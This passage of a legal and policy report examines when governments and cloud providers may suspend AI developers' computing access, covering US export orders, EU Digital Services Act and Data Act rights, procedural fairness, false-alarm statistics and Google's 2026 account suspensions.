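A government order is valid only if a law authorizes it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the US government broad power over exports and over transfers of American technology abroad. The November rule stays fairly close to what the Act covers because it regulates chips and changes in how data centres use them. A challenger could argue that renting out a machine transfers nothing, and could quote Lawler and other members of Congress who thought a new law was necessary. The government would answer that Congress has long allowed it to restrict exports based on how the buyer will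 use them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. That is very unusual. It might support an argument that the bureau did not exercise its own judgment, but that argument would be hard to win because a president can normally coordinate what departments do.

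The June order looks easier to challenge. According to Wiley, the bureau had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, provided that they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology. People who use Fable 5 send it text and receive answers, but never receive the model's weights. Anthropic could therefore have argued that there was no export to control. The government could have replied that answers explaining how to carry out a cyberattack are controlled technology, but that would hardly justify blocking people with harmless requests, such as help with a cover letter.

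It is hard to get a court to consider such arguments. The 2018 Act exempts most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still claim that an order violates the Constitution or clearly exceeds what Congress authorised, but both claims are harder to prove than a claim that the agency acted unreasonably. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess officials on national security, especially when some of the evidence is secret. The Anthropic order lasted only 18 days, so even a fairly quick court might have ruled after it ended.

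#### The orders against TikTok

Courts have stopped the US government from ordering a hosting cut-off. In 2020 the Commerce Department tried to use emergency economic powers to ban several kinds of business with the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, including hosting its data and traffic. A federal judge blocked the ban in October, shortly before the hosting restrictions were due to take effect, and a second judge ruled against the government in December. Both found that the department had probably exceeded its powers, because the emergency law protects the exchange of "informational materials" such as films and photographs.

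The result changed after Congress passed a law in 2024 that prohibited companies from hosting TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, with penalties of up to $5,000 for each American user. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. It accepted that the government had good reason to worry about China collecting data on 170 million Americans, and that the law was not aimed at what TikTok's users said.

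An AI customer would probably fare much the same. Halden would have a reasonable chance against an official who stretched an old export or emergency law to stop its training. It would have a much weaker case against a new statute that clearly authorised the order for a security reason unrelated to anyone's opinions.

### Informal pressure on providers

Officials sometimes prefer to ask a provider privately to cut off a customer rather than order it to. A private request needs no statute and gives the customer no order to appeal, and the provider can present the cut-off as its own decision.

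In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not use threats against a third party to punish or suppress speech. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, had told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook some of its unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court let the NRA's claim go ahead, but an appeals court later found that Vullo was personally immune from damages.

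Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned any consequences. A regulator who sends a cloud provider a published safety study is probably persuading, while one who asks the provider to drop Halden and then mentions the provider's pending export licences is probably coercing.

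Officials sometimes pressure AI companies openly. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, vowed export controls if AI labs did not cooperate with the government, according to a headline that appeared with The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose*. If Sacks's account of the June dispute is right, the White House first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw its model and used its legal power only after the company refused.

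*Vullo* would not necessarily help in either situation, because its protection is for speech. A customer would have to show that officials wanted to punish its views, for example because its chief executive had criticised the president's AI policy. If the officials were worried about cyberattacks, the customer's case would be much weaker, however threatening they had been. The customer would also need evidence that the pressure caused the cut-off. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, the Court rejected a suit over pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not adequately link the removal of their posts to officials' actions. A provider that wants to keep its licences has little reason to help a customer prove such a link.

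### Privacy, speech and compelled monitoring

A government that wants providers to cut off dangerous customers may also want them to look for such customers. The Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches, does not apply when AWS scans requests for its own reasons. But if a law required the scan, AWS could become the government's agent, and a customer could argue that reading its data required a warrant. The law that requires providers to report child sexual abuse material avoids much of this problem because it does not require them to search for it.

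The law protects records of who rents machines less than it protects the contents of those machines. In 1974, the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that banks report large transactions, and a requirement to report large rentals of chips would be quite similar. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a law that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because a hotel had no chance to challenge the demand before facing a penalty. Cloud providers could make the same objection to a law that gave inspectors instant access to customer records.

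Objections to monitoring grow stronger as it reveals more about the customer's work. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required the government to get a warrant for records of a phone's past locations, even though the phone company already held them, because they revealed so much about a person's life. A log of how many chips Halden used reveals very little by comparison, but the law firm's prompts could reveal a client's divorce or a planned takeover.

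The First Amendment may also limit these orders. A US appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that it protects computer source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. No comparable ruling settles whether model weights or a training run count as speech. Even if they do, a limit on the number of chips would be fairly easy to defend, because it applies regardless of what the model is trained on. A duty to stop models that produce "harmful" ideas would be much harder to defend, because the provider would have to judge content on the government's behalf.

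Compelled monitoring can do harm even when it is constitutional. Researchers who study malicious software might avoid rented machines if they expected each test to be reported to the authorities. Defenders of monitoring can fairly answer that banks report suspicious payments and most people still keep their accounts. That comparison is more convincing for identity checks and usage totals than for reading prompts, which contain far more information than a bank statement.

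### State right-to-compute laws

Montana passed a Right to Compute Act in 2025. It requires government restrictions on the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. This is close to the strictest test American courts use. Other states have considered similar laws.

If a Montana agency ordered a provider to stop every training run above a certain size, Halden could demand proof that no milder measure would work. The agency could more easily defend an order to stop one model that was attacking a hospital.

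These laws protect less than their name suggests. Montana's Act limits what the government may do, so it would not help if AWS suspended Halden under the AWS customer agreement. The Act also cannot override federal law, so the June order and the November rule would have applied just as strongly in Montana.

### When two countries disagree

A provider that operates in several countries may be unable to obey all of their governments. SAP's Indian arm faced this problem in the Nayara case, and the November rule could cause similar conflicts. China has threatened countermeasures, and a 2021 Chinese law lets companies sue those who carry out foreign restrictions that China considers discriminatory. A Singapore provider that cut off a Chinese developer in February to satisfy the US government could therefore face a claim in a Chinese court. If it had no staff or assets in China, it would probably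 take that risk.

The International Criminal Court became the best-known example in Europe. The court, based in The Hague, had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions, which the US government imposed on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The sanctions prohibited American companies from providing services to him. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss service.

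Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both statements can be true if only Khan's account went offline, but they leave it unclear whether Microsoft or the court switched it off. The court risked losing all its Microsoft services if the whole institution were sanctioned, and it later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

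European law offered Khan little protection. A 1996 EU law forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions, but only those on a list, and the sanctions against the court were not on it when Khan lost the account. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the American government from enforcing the sanctions against two American human-rights advocates who worked with the court, ruling that the restrictions probably violated their freedom of speech. The ruling did not help Khan, who is British.

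#### Microsoft's promise to Europe

Two weeks before the Associated Press published its report, Microsoft had promised to resist broader orders, those requiring it to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe. It said it would "promptly and vigorously" contest such an order from any government, in court if necessary, and would write this commitment into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It also planned to keep copies of its software code in Switzerland and to arrange for European partners to continue its services if it lost in court.

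The promise is valuable because Microsoft can afford years of litigation and has a large European business to protect. Without it, a customer would have to bring the case itself, possibly in an American court that doubted its right to sue. But Microsoft did not promise to disobey an order, so it would have to stop the services while the case continued unless a judge suspended the order, and most customers could not wait for the result. It is also uncertain whether an order against one official or company counts as an order to suspend "cloud operations in Europe".

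The arrangement with European partners would work better for email than for AI. Partners could use the stored code to run familiar software on their own machines, but they would also need thousands of advanced chips to take over a large AI service. The November rule shows how quickly the United States can restrict the supply of such chips. The promise would not cover another company's model. If a European business had been using Fable 5 through Microsoft in June 2026, Microsoft would have had no order of its own to contest, because the government had sent the letter to Anthropic.

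## European rules on notice, reasons and unfair terms

A business customer in the European Union has some rights that its cloud contract cannot remove. The provider may have to explain a suspension and let the customer move its data elsewhere, and some of the provider's harshest contract terms may be unenforceable. But no general EU law entitles the customer to a warning before a suspension, and it is uncertain how far these protections apply to a dispute about AI training.

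These rights depend on where the customer is located, not where the machines are. If Halden is an American company with no European office, it does not gain them by renting chips in Frankfurt. A French company has them even if its chips are in Virginia.

### The duty to explain a suspension

The duty to give reasons comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which the EU's law database, EUR-Lex (2026), lists as in force. The Act treats cloud computing as hosting, so its duties for hosts apply to a provider that stores a customer's code, training data and checkpoints.

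Article 14 requires a provider to publish the restrictions it places on customers' information and to apply them in a "diligent, objective and proportionate" way, with due regard to customers' rights, including the freedom to conduct a business. This arguably requires AWS at least to consider milder measures, which its own suspension clause does not require. If the only problem were one folder of stolen data, AWS would find it hard to justify suspending the entire account.

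Article 17 requires the provider to send the customer a statement of reasons. The statement must set out the facts, the law or contract term that the provider relies on, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision. A bare message about "suspicious activity" would not be enough. The statement must arrive no later than the day the restriction starts, so a provider can send it when it cuts off the service.

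### Does suspending a training run count?

Article 17, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, applies only when a provider acts because "information provided by the recipient of the service" is illegal or breaks the provider's terms. It therefore doesn't cover a suspension over unpaid bills. It probably doesn't cover suspending a customer for training a very large model without reporting it either, since the provider objects to the customer's conduct and not to anything in the customer's files.

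The customer could reply that the Act defines illegal content as information that breaks the law either in itself or in relation to an activity, and that the weights are information the provider considers unlawful because of how the customer produced them. This reading is possible but strained, because lawmakers wrote the text mainly for posts, pictures and product listings. The argument is much stronger if the provider objects to the training data itself, for example because it contains illegal images.

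By contrast, if abusive prompts lead a provider to cut off the law firm that calls its hosted model, the reason clearly concerns information that the firm provided. But a hosted model service may not count as hosting, a doubt that also applies to the liability exemption.

A provider also has some choice in how it describes its reasons. If it calls a customer a security risk, it can argue that Article 17 does not apply, but it would have to explain the same suspension if it cited the customer's data. A cautious provider will probably send a statement anyway, because writing one takes little work and a breach of the Act can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

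### Appeals and published figures

Article 20 gives users at least six months after a decision to appeal internally for free, and software alone may not decide the appeal. However, the article covers only online platforms, which are hosting services that spread their users' information to the public. The preamble excludes cloud services that merely supply the storage and computing behind someone else's website or app. The Act's system of independent dispute bodies also covers only online platforms.

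If Halden had a European office, it could normally appeal under the Act if a public model-sharing site removed its weights, but not if its cloud provider suspended the machines it had used to train the model. The difference makes sense in a law concerned with public debate, but losing the machines would probably do Halden more damage.

The Act also requires all but the smallest cloud providers to publish yearly figures on the restrictions they impose. The figures reveal little about AI customers, because the European Commission's reporting template has headings for fraud, privacy and intellectual property but none for AI training. Cloud providers, unlike online platforms, do not have to send their statements of reasons to a public database, so a suspended customer has no easy way to find out how its provider treated similar cases.

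### Unfair contract terms

The European Parliament and Council's *Data Act* (2023) has applied since 12 September 2025. Under Article 13, certain unfair terms that one company imposes on another are not binding. The rest of the contract normally stays in force, and the companies cannot agree to exclude the article.

| Term | Treatment under Article 13 | Cloud clause that it might affect |
|---|---|---|
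| Limits liability for deliberate acts or gross negligence | Always unfair | A liability cap that covers deliberate deletion of a customer's weights |
| Excludes any remedy when the other side fails to perform | Always unfair | A ban on all claims over lost data |
| Gives one side the exclusive right to interpret the contract | Always unfair | A clause that makes the provider's reading of its own policy final |
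| Prevents a customer from copying its data during the contract or for a reasonable time afterwards | Presumed unfair | AWS's refusal of the 30-day retrieval period after a termination for cause |
| Allows termination at unreasonably short notice | Presumed unfair, unless there are "serious grounds" | Termination on 30 days' notice, if the customer cannot find other chips in time |

If the Act presumes a term unfair, the provider can still defend it by showing that it is fair in the particular case. The Act does not define "serious grounds". Strong evidence that a customer's model was attacking a hospital would surely qualify, but a vague suspicion probably would not.

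#### What Article 13 does not cover

The article applies only to terms about access to and use of data, and about liability and remedies for data-related obligations. Weights and checkpoints probably count as data, which the Act defines as any digital representation of acts, facts or information, but computing time does not. A customer may therefore be able to challenge AWS's power to lock it out of its files but not AWS's power to stop its machines, even though the same clause grants both.

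The customer would have a good answer in the article's text if AWS went further and argued that the article protects companies that share data with each other, not a customer that stores its own. When a court judges whether notice was too short, it must consider whether the other company could switch to "an alternative and comparable service", which fits a cloud contract well.

The standard for unfairness is also high, because a term must grossly deviate from good commercial practice. The preamble accepts that most one-sided business terms are valid. Providers can point out that all their main competitors reserve a right to suspend, so a customer would have to persuade the court that a common practice can still fall short of good commercial practice.

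#### The need to negotiate first

Article 13 protects a customer only against terms the provider imposed, meaning terms the customer tried to negotiate but could not influence. According to the preamble, a term the customer simply accepted does not count as imposed, so a company that clicks "accept" without objecting may get no protection. The provider has to prove that it did not impose the term, but a customer with no record of trying to change it would still have a weak case. A customer is therefore better off asking in writing for specific changes before signing and keeping the provider's refusal.

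The European Commission's *Draft Commission Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms* (2025) contains standard clauses that a customer could propose for a cloud contract, including clauses on termination, exit, liability and changes to the contract. According to the law firm BCLP's *EU Data Act* (2025), the clauses are aimed particularly at small and medium-sized companies. Providers do not have to accept them, and AWS is unlikely to rewrite its contract for a small customer, but a refusal would be useful evidence that AWS had imposed its own terms.

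Article 13 applies to contracts that companies concluded after 12 September 2025. From 12 September 2027 it will also apply to older contracts, but only if they have no end date or run until at least January 2034. A customer that opened an open-ended cloud account in 2024 therefore can't rely on Article 13 until September 2027, unless it can show that it made a new contract after 12 September 2025.

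### Moving data to another provider

The Data Act also gives customers a right to switch providers. A contract may require up to two months' notice from the customer. The provider then normally has up to 30 days to help the customer move, and must keep the service running during that time. Afterwards, the customer has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data.

If the provider cannot technically complete the move in 30 days, it must explain why within 14 working days of the request, and may then take up to seven months. From 12 January 2027, it must not charge for the switch. The Dutch competition authority is preparing guidance with a 28-question checklist for cloud contracts, according to *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says* (Rijo, 2026).

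These rules are for customers who choose to leave. They do not stop a provider from ending the contract or mention suspended customers. If a suspended customer asked to switch, the provider could argue that it only had to continue the services due under the contract, and that the contract allowed it to stop them. The customer could answer that the Act forbids contractual and technical obstacles to moving data, and that a locked account is one. This is a good argument for getting access to stored files, but a weaker one for restarting the machines.

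The right covers the customer's own data and software, which should include any model weights the customer trained itself, but not another company's intellectual property. A law firm that paid for a version of Claude adapted to its documents could take the documents with it, but probably not the adapted model.

Customers can start an exit on two months' notice, but the law firm Taylor Wessing calls it "frustratingly unclear" how providers must carry it out. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, it is unsettled whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or only move its data. The scope of the rules is also disputed. They apply to computing from a "shared pool", so a provider might argue that a whole cluster leased to one developer falls outside them.

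#### Proposed amendments

The current Data Act rules still apply while the EU negotiates changes to them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

The Council's text, as Greenberg Traurig describes it, would exempt some older contracts from most of the switching rules. The exemption would not cover companies that rent out basic computing infrastructure, so most customers who rent chips would keep their switching rights. The text would also expressly allow proportionate penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early, so a customer that moved away after a suspension might have to pay one. The firm lists no change to Article 13 among the main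 changes.

The package would also repeal parts of a 2019 regulation on online platforms, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). That regulation normally entitles a business to 30 days' notice and a statement of reasons before a platform terminates its account. It covers only marketplaces and similar services through which businesses reach consumers, not cloud services.

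### Stronger terms for financial firms

Banks, insurers and other financial firms can get better protection under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. DORA requires every contract between these firms and their technology suppliers to include minimum notice periods for termination and to let the firm recover its data in an accessible format when the contract ends.

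If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also require the supplier to continue the service for an adequate transition period while the firm moves elsewhere. The firm also needs a tested exit plan. A bank that used a rented model to detect fraud would therefore have a contractual right to continued service after a termination, whereas an ordinary AWS customer might lose access to all services immediately.

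DORA does not set the length of the transition or clearly prevent an emergency suspension, so a provider could still argue that it had to stop an attack immediately. But the bank has more bargaining power than most customers, because the law does not allow it to sign without these terms.

### A Paris start-up suspended without warning

Orsel, an invented Paris start-up, rents 4,000 chips from AWS's European company for a 90-day training run. At the chip speed assumed for Halden, the run will take about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass that threshold.

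On 7 December 2026, after 80 days of training, AWS suspends Orsel's account without warning. In its email, AWS says only that it suspects a breach of the AI Act. Orsel notified the Commission months ago and has the receipt, but AWS did not ask for it.

AWS cannot claim that the AI Act forced it to act, because the duty to notify the Commission falls on the developer, not on the company that rents out the chips. A provider that cites the Act should also check that the relevant rule already applies. Changes that postponed some of the Act's deadlines have been in force since July, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), but the duty to notify already applies.

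| What Orsel can demand | From whom | By when | Position of a US customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the suspension | AWS, if Article 17 covers the case | 7 December, the day of the suspension | No general right in law; Google's contract promises reasons on request |
| A proportionate response | AWS, if Article 14 covers the case | No fixed deadline | Can claim that AWS acted unreasonably or in bad faith under the contract |
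| Its weights and data | AWS, under the switching rules | Normally by 9 March 2027, with at least 30 more days to retrieve them | Depends on the contract |
| An investigation | Arcom, the French media regulator, for the Digital Services Act; Arcep, the telecoms regulator, for cloud switching | No fixed deadline | No specialised regulator for cloud suspensions |
| A decision on a switching dispute | A certified dispute body, if one is available | 90 days after the request | Arbitration, if both sides have agreed to it |
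| A temporary order for service or data | A court | As soon as the judge is willing to rule | Can ask a US court for a preliminary injunction |

Arcom would probably have to pass the complaint to Luxembourg, where AWS's European company is based. The dispute body's decision would bind AWS only if both companies had agreed beforehand to be bound by it. EU countries do not have to set up such bodies.

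The date for recovering the weights assumes that Orsel makes its switching request on the day of the suspension and that AWS insists on the full two months' notice and 30-day transition. Orsel would then wait up to 92 days for its weights. If it still had its training data and could find 4,000 chips elsewhere, it could repeat the full 80-day training run in less time than that, for about $23 million.

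Orsel should therefore ask a court for its latest checkpoint immediately. With the checkpoint and equivalent chips, it could finish the remaining ten days elsewhere for about $2.9 million. French judges can order temporary measures in urgent cases, and EU law may allow a Paris court to do so even if the contract sends the main dispute to Luxembourg. Orsel could rely on the Data Act's ban on obstacles to moving data as well as on its contract, which gives it a clear advantage over a US customer making the same request.

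If Article 17 applies, Orsel could also claim compensation for losses that the missing explanation caused. This is normally hard to prove, because the suspension itself causes most of the damage. Orsel has an unusually good case, since it could have sent AWS the receipt within minutes if the email had named the rule. AWS would reply that it owed no explanation under Article 17 because its objection concerned an unreported training run, not information that Orsel had provided, and a court might well agree.

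Orsel would be in a weaker position if it had never notified the Commission. AWS would have been right about the breach, and Orsel could argue only that suspending the whole account was excessive because Orsel could have filed the notice the same day.

Suppose a bank uses an earlier Orsel model that runs on the same AWS account. DORA entitles the bank to certain contract terms with Orsel, but the bank has no contract with AWS and cannot make AWS restore the account. Orsel may therefore owe the bank continued service without having machines of its own to provide it.

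## Notice, reasons, appeal and conflicts of interest

Most cloud customers have no general legal right to a warning, an explanation or an appeal when a provider cuts them off. Even in the European Union, a provider that owes a customer a statement of reasons is allowed to wait until the day the service stops to send it. Providers therefore decide how fairly to treat customers they suspect of wrongdoing.

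A fair procedure has seven separate parts:

- a rule the customer could have known in advance;
- notice before the measure begins;
- reasons;
- a measure in proportion to the breach;
- a chance to answer;
- review by someone independent of the first decision;
- care for the customer's own users.

Notice, reasons and appeal are separate, so a provider can get one right and another wrong. For example, if it sends Halden a full explanation at the moment the machines stop, Halden has reasons but no notice.

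Halden's provider may owe it more than the contract requires, because few companies can supply 10,000 chips at short notice and Halden had no say in the standard terms. The provider may also be enforcing rules on behalf of a government, which would often have to offer a hearing if it enforced them itself. A small web host with hundreds of competitors perhaps owes its customers only what the contract requires.

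In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the US Supreme Court set out how courts decide how much procedure the government owes someone. They weigh what the person could lose, how likely a mistake is, how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the burden those safeguards would place on the public. The Constitution does not impose this test on AWS or Google, but it is a sensible way to decide how much procedure cloud customers should get. For example, a company that could lose a $43 million training run should get more than a form to fill in.

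### Rules, reasons and proportion

A customer can obey a rule only if it can find and understand it. Earlier in 2026, Google blocked some users of Antigravity, its AI coding tool, who had connected it to outside software such as OpenClaw. Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity, said "malicious usage" had slowed the service and Google had needed to shut off that usage quickly, according to VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage cutting off OpenClaw users*. He acknowledged that some users had not known they were breaking the terms. Google later announced in a developer forum thread, *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*, that it was automatically restoring all the affected accounts.

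Providers have good reason to keep a general clause about serious danger, because people find new ways to misuse AI faster than anyone can write rules against them, and a precise list of banned uses shows bad actors what is still allowed. But this does not justify suspending a customer without warning for a first breach of an obscure rule about connecting software.

Giving reasons lets an innocent customer correct a mistake, but it can also show a guilty one how to avoid detection. If Anthropic had told the owner of the Singapore account that it was detected because of work done on a particular Sunday, other customers would have learned to avoid working on Sundays. A provider can reduce this problem by naming the rule, the conduct and the time while keeping its detection method secret. An innocent company told only that its staff appear to be in China could still reply with its Singapore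 payroll records.

A proportionate measure stops the breach and as little else as possible. But an IaaS provider may not know which workload is responsible, and a customer who loses one service may continue the breach through another. The provider may therefore have to suspend some harmless workloads in the first hour and restore them as it learns more.

### Notice to a customer who might copy the weights

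Notice gives an honest customer time to save its work, warn its users and perhaps prevent the cut-off, but it also gives a dishonest one time to copy its model's weights and leave. Copying can take only minutes, so even an hour's notice could make the cut-off pointless.

This objection is very strong when the model itself is dangerous. It is much weaker when the danger comes from what the customer is doing with the provider's machines, or when the customer has only failed to file a report and so has little reason to flee.

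A provider might be able to give notice and still protect the model's weights by first slowing the account's outgoing traffic. At ten megabits a second, copying an 810-gigabyte model would take seven and a half days, but the connection could still carry about 400 three-kilobyte text answers a second. The provider could then give the customer, for example, 24 hours to reply, and most of the customer's users might notice nothing. The customer could shrink the weights to a quarter of their size with some loss of quality, but copying them would still take almost two days.

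This would not work against a customer that had already made a copy or had its own network line. It would also badly disrupt a company whose model produces video. But it is much milder than suspension, and the provider can lift it immediately.

The internet's naming system has used a similar method since 2013. When a trademark owner complains about a clear case of abuse under the Uniform Rapid Suspension procedure, the registry operator locks the disputed web address within 24 hours of receiving notice. The lock prevents the holder from transferring the address but leaves the website online. The holder then has 14 days to respond before an outside examiner decides. A cloud provider would need a much shorter deadline and could not leave an attack running while it waited for an answer.

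### Acting first and reviewing afterwards

If Halden's agent is breaking into a hospital's network, the provider should stop it at once and hear Halden's side later. US courts allow governments to do the same in urgent cases. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after a test found a drug in a horse. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could act before a hearing. But it ruled against the state because the law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards and gave officials up to 30 days after the hearing to decide, so the trainer could have served the whole suspension before learning that it was a mistake.

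A cloud customer can be in the same position. Each hour of a suspension costs Halden $30,000 in idle chips, so a four-hour review costs it $120,000 and a week-long one about $5 million. A promise of "prompt" review therefore gives little protection without a deadline in hours, at least for customers of this size.

The provider also needs an incentive to meet the deadline. Under AWS's standard terms, AWS may bill a customer for the period of a suspension even if it later reinstates the account. If a provider had to waive those charges whenever it had suspended a customer wrongly, it would bear part of the cost of its delay.

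Even a fast review cannot undo all the damage from a suspension. Google restored Railway's account within minutes, but Railway's customers were offline for about eight hours. Providers should therefore give notice first when a day's delay would do no harm, as is usually the case when a customer has not filed a report. Prompt review is a good substitute for notice when the danger is immediate and the provider preserves the customer's data.

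### A chance to answer and an independent reviewer

The customer often knows something the provider does not, for example that an apparent attack was a security test. Some customers will lie, and a small customer's fees may not cover the time it takes to read every reply.

The result may be an appeal form that nobody seems to read. In *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity*, another thread on Google's forum, a user complained of submitting the form several times without a response. The user blamed the suspension on an incompatible old version of the software, not a breach of the terms. This is only the user's account, but a provider could prevent such complaints fairly cheaply by promising that a person will read one reply from each customer by a fixed time.

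Reviewers are less likely to defend a mistaken suspension if they did not order it. A second employee can review the decision within hours but still works for the provider. An outside expert is more independent but would need access to confidential logs, and perhaps to the weights of a dangerous model. The expert might also be too cautious to restore an account, because wrongly restoring one could cause a disaster.

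British construction law offers a compromise between speed and independence. Since 1998, either side in most building disputes has been able to ask an outside adjudicator for a decision, normally within 28 days. The decision binds both sides unless a court, an arbitrator or a settlement later replaces it. Cloud disputes would need an answer in a day or two, so the provider and the customer would have to choose the adjudicator before a dispute began. This arrangement would be worth the expense for Halden but hardly for the law firm.

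### The customer's own users

The people who depend on a suspended customer have usually done nothing wrong. If Halden's model went offline during a working day, the law firm might miss a court deadline because of a breach it knew nothing about.

A provider cannot let those users shield the customer completely, because a company could then become almost impossible to suspend by attracting enough of them. Some users may also be the source of the problem, such as criminals who pay Halden for help with malware.

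The provider can still treat the users separately from the company. It could block new sign-ups and stop training while leaving the existing service running for a few days, or keep a read-only copy of users' files available after everything else has stopped. This works well for stored documents and billing disputes, but doesn't help when the model's answers are the danger.

### When most flags are wrong

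Suppose a provider screens 100,000 accounts, of which 100 break its rules. Its software catches 95% of the violators and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts. It therefore flags 95 violators and 999 of the 99,900 innocent accounts. Only 95 of the 1,094 flags, or about 9%, are correct.

As in the earlier screening example, violators are rare, so the provider would have to cut its false-alarm rate from one in 100 to about one in 9,500 for 90% of its flags to be right.

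If the provider suspended every flagged account automatically, it would cut off more than ten innocent customers for each violator. If a wrongful suspension costs an innocent customer $20,000 on average, the total cost would be almost $20 million, and each of the 95 correct suspensions would have to prevent more than $210,000 of harm to justify it. Automatic suspension is even harder to justify if a person could check each flag within a few hours, because its only added benefit would be the harm it prevents during those hours.

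Repeated screening increases an innocent customer's risk of wrongful suspension. If the provider screened every account monthly, and each month's errors were independent, an innocent customer would have an 11% chance of being wrongly suspended at least once in a year.

The same software is much more useful when the provider already has other evidence. The table compares three ways of using it. The second adds another test, which catches 95% of the remaining violators and wrongly confirms 5% of the remaining innocent customers. The third applies the original software only to accounts with credible complaints against them, on the assumption that half belong to violators.

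| Accounts screened | Violators among them | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 100 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| The 1,094 flagged accounts, with a second test | 95 | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| 200 accounts named in credible complaints | 100 | 95 | 1 | 99% |

The second result assumes that the two tests make unrelated errors. If the same burst of traffic triggers both, the second will repeat many of the first one's errors. A person who asks the customer for an explanation is more likely to catch them, because the customer's answer is new information.

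Automatic suspension therefore makes sense only in the few cases where the evidence is much stronger than an ordinary flag and the harm would happen before anyone could check.

### Google's mistaken suspension of November 2026

On 28 November 2026, a developer known as Noah posted on X a screenshot of a disabled Google account, which millions of people saw. Sharma (2026) writes in *A Google account ban just went viral* that Noah had been trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity. Many developers concluded that they could lose their email, photos and files by using Google's AI tools.

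*Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* (Copes, 2026) explains that Google's automated fraud detection was actually set off when Noah activated a free trial on an account that had been idle for some time. In its message, Google had accused the account of being part of a group used to break its policies, possibly by a computer program, and warned that it would consider deleting the account from October 2027. Google restored the account within a day and called the suspension "a mistake on our part" that had nothing to do with AI usage.

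Google reviewed the case quickly, but Sharma pointed out that Noah had a viral post and a direct contact at Google DeepMind, while most people have only the appeal form. Google also promised to let more people unlock their accounts by text message. That should help people whose accounts were wrongly locked, but it would not help customers Google had deliberately suspended for breaking a rule.

On 1 December Google rewrote Antigravity's terms. The old version allowed Google to suspend or terminate a user's "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts". Under the new version, users who breach the terms can lose only their access to Antigravity, and they can appeal to get it back. Google adds that this "will have no impact on your broader Google account", according to Sharma (2026) in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*.

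Limiting the sanction to the misused service reduces the damage from a false alarm. If losing a coding tool costs an innocent user $1,000 instead of the $20,000 assumed above, each correct suspension needs to prevent only about $10,500 of harm to outweigh the harm from wrongful ones. A provider that keeps its sanctions narrow can therefore act sooner, on weaker evidence. Narrow sanctions also give people less reason to avoid the provider's products. Some developers had said they would use Google's models only from a spare account, or not at all.

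But the new promise would not have kept Noah's account open, because Google locked it for suspected hijacking, not for breaking Antigravity's rules. A narrow block would make little sense against a real hijacker, who could use the stolen account to reach every connected service. Google needs fewer false alarms and faster recovery in suspected hijacking cases.

The promise also concerns a coding tool used by individuals, not Google's contracts with companies that rent its machines. Google's extra terms for the most powerful models on its cloud still allow much wider suspensions. An error about one person can also affect a business if that person is the only owner of its cloud project, so Halden could lose its training run just as Noah lost an inbox.

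### Providers that compete with their customers

Independent review matters even more when the provider would gain from the customer's failure. Google rents chips to AI developers and sells its own Gemini models. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Amazon, whose warning about Anthropic's model led to the June order, also sells its own models.

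These interests can lead a provider to find reasons to suspend a competitor while overlooking the same conduct by a company it partly owns. A customer has trouble proving such bias, because a provider that wants to hurt a competitor can cite the same clause and send the same email as one that fears an attack.

A suspension may be a pretext if the provider tolerated the same conduct by its own model team, ignored a good explanation from the customer, or offered the customer's users a replacement on the day of the suspension. The provider could reduce suspicion by applying each rule to its own models and keeping its sales staff out of suspension decisions. An outside reviewer could check whether the provider had treated similar cases alike.

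### Refusal to deal in US law

Antitrust law provides a narrow remedy for some of these conflicts. Parler alleged an agreement between AWS and Twitter. A customer that accuses a provider of acting alone would instead sue under section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means.

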